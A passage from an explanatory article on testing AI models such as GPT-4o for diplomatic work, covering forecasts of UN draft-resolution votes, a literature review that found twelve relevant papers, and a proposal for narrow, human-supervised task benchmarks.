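| None | 35 | 14 | V is more than 1.4 times C |
| 30 of the 35 that the model caught | 5 | 14 | V is more than 3.8 times C |
| All 35 | 0 | 14 | Never |

GPT-4o's accuracy is the same in every row. A small mission with few contacts may be in the first row and a permanent member in the last, which supports the idea that small states have the most to gain. But a small state that leads a draft takes part in the talks and may know a good deal about that text, so the model might be more useful to it on drafts that other states lead.

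A forecast that a draft will pass can mislead too. Of the 940 drafts that GPT-4o predicted would pass, 18 (1.9%) failed, compared with 5.4% of all drafts. A sponsor might stop lobbying after such a forecast and lose a vote that more work would have won. All these counts may also overstate the model's forecasting ability, since it could have memorized some of the results.

### Twelve papers and a proposal for smaller tests

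Research on these questions is scarce. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records and found 12 relevant papers, or about 0.015%. Five examine statecraft directly, including *DiplomacyAgent* and the wargame study by Lamparth and colleagues. The other seven use stand-ins, mainly the board game Diplomacy and Civilization-style games.

The exact count is uncertain. Pozniak and Sania cite UNBench and the CFPD benchmark, but neither is among the five direct evaluations. They checked 500 of the records that their keyword search had excluded and found no missed papers. Even if those 500 were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 0.6%, or about 470 papers among all the excluded records. The tiny percentage of relevant papers means little by itself, because most AI research has nothing to do with foreign policy. It is more informative that over half of the papers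 they found are about games.

Pozniak and Sania argue that foreign policy is hard to test for reasons that better data won't remove. The range of possible actions is practically unlimited. Governments hide or misrepresent what they want, and nobody can observe what would have happened under a different policy. Governments also pursue several goals at once, such as security, legitimacy and survival in office, so people disagree about what counts as success, and Pozniak and Sania call defining it "partly a political act."

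A recorded vote avoids some of these problems, because everyone can agree on how China voted, but it can't settle what counts as success.

Pozniak and Sania suggest testing models on separate parts of a diplomat's work, including mapping each actor's interests, spotting signs of escalation, listing policy options, reviewing a draft's wording and monitoring compliance with an agreement. For each task, researchers would define the model's output and the point at which responsibility returns to a person. They would also specify which parts they can score directly, which parts experts must judge, and which parts the test should leave unresolved.

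One such task for a UN delegation could be to compare a new draft with last year's resolution and list every changed obligation. Specialists could agree on the correct list in advance, and a missed change would be a clear error. A good score would support using the model for that comparison. It wouldn't show that the delegation votes more wisely as a result, because people still have to combine the results of such tasks, and how well they do that needs its own test.

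Pozniak and Sania want limited tests of particular tasks in work that people supervise, and they see no use in ranking models on diplomacy as a whole. This is their reply to critics who may object that foreign policy should not be benchmarked at all. They acknowledge the concern that a benchmark can oversimplify contested political judgment and separate human responsibility from the moral questions involved. A model that topped a diplomacy ranking might look like an authority on what a country should do, when it had only matched the preferences of whoever wrote the answer key.

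This answers the objection well for tasks such as comparing two texts, where governments with opposite aims could accept the same answer key. It is less convincing for listing policy options. One proposed criterion for that task is whether the list includes non-escalatory alternatives. This reflects a view about good policy that many people share, but a government trying to deter an attack might give it less weight. Without tests, ministries could still use models for such tasks, but they would have to rely on suppliers' claims or their own impressions. Test designers could publish their criteria and score each one separately, so that a ministry can apply its own weights.
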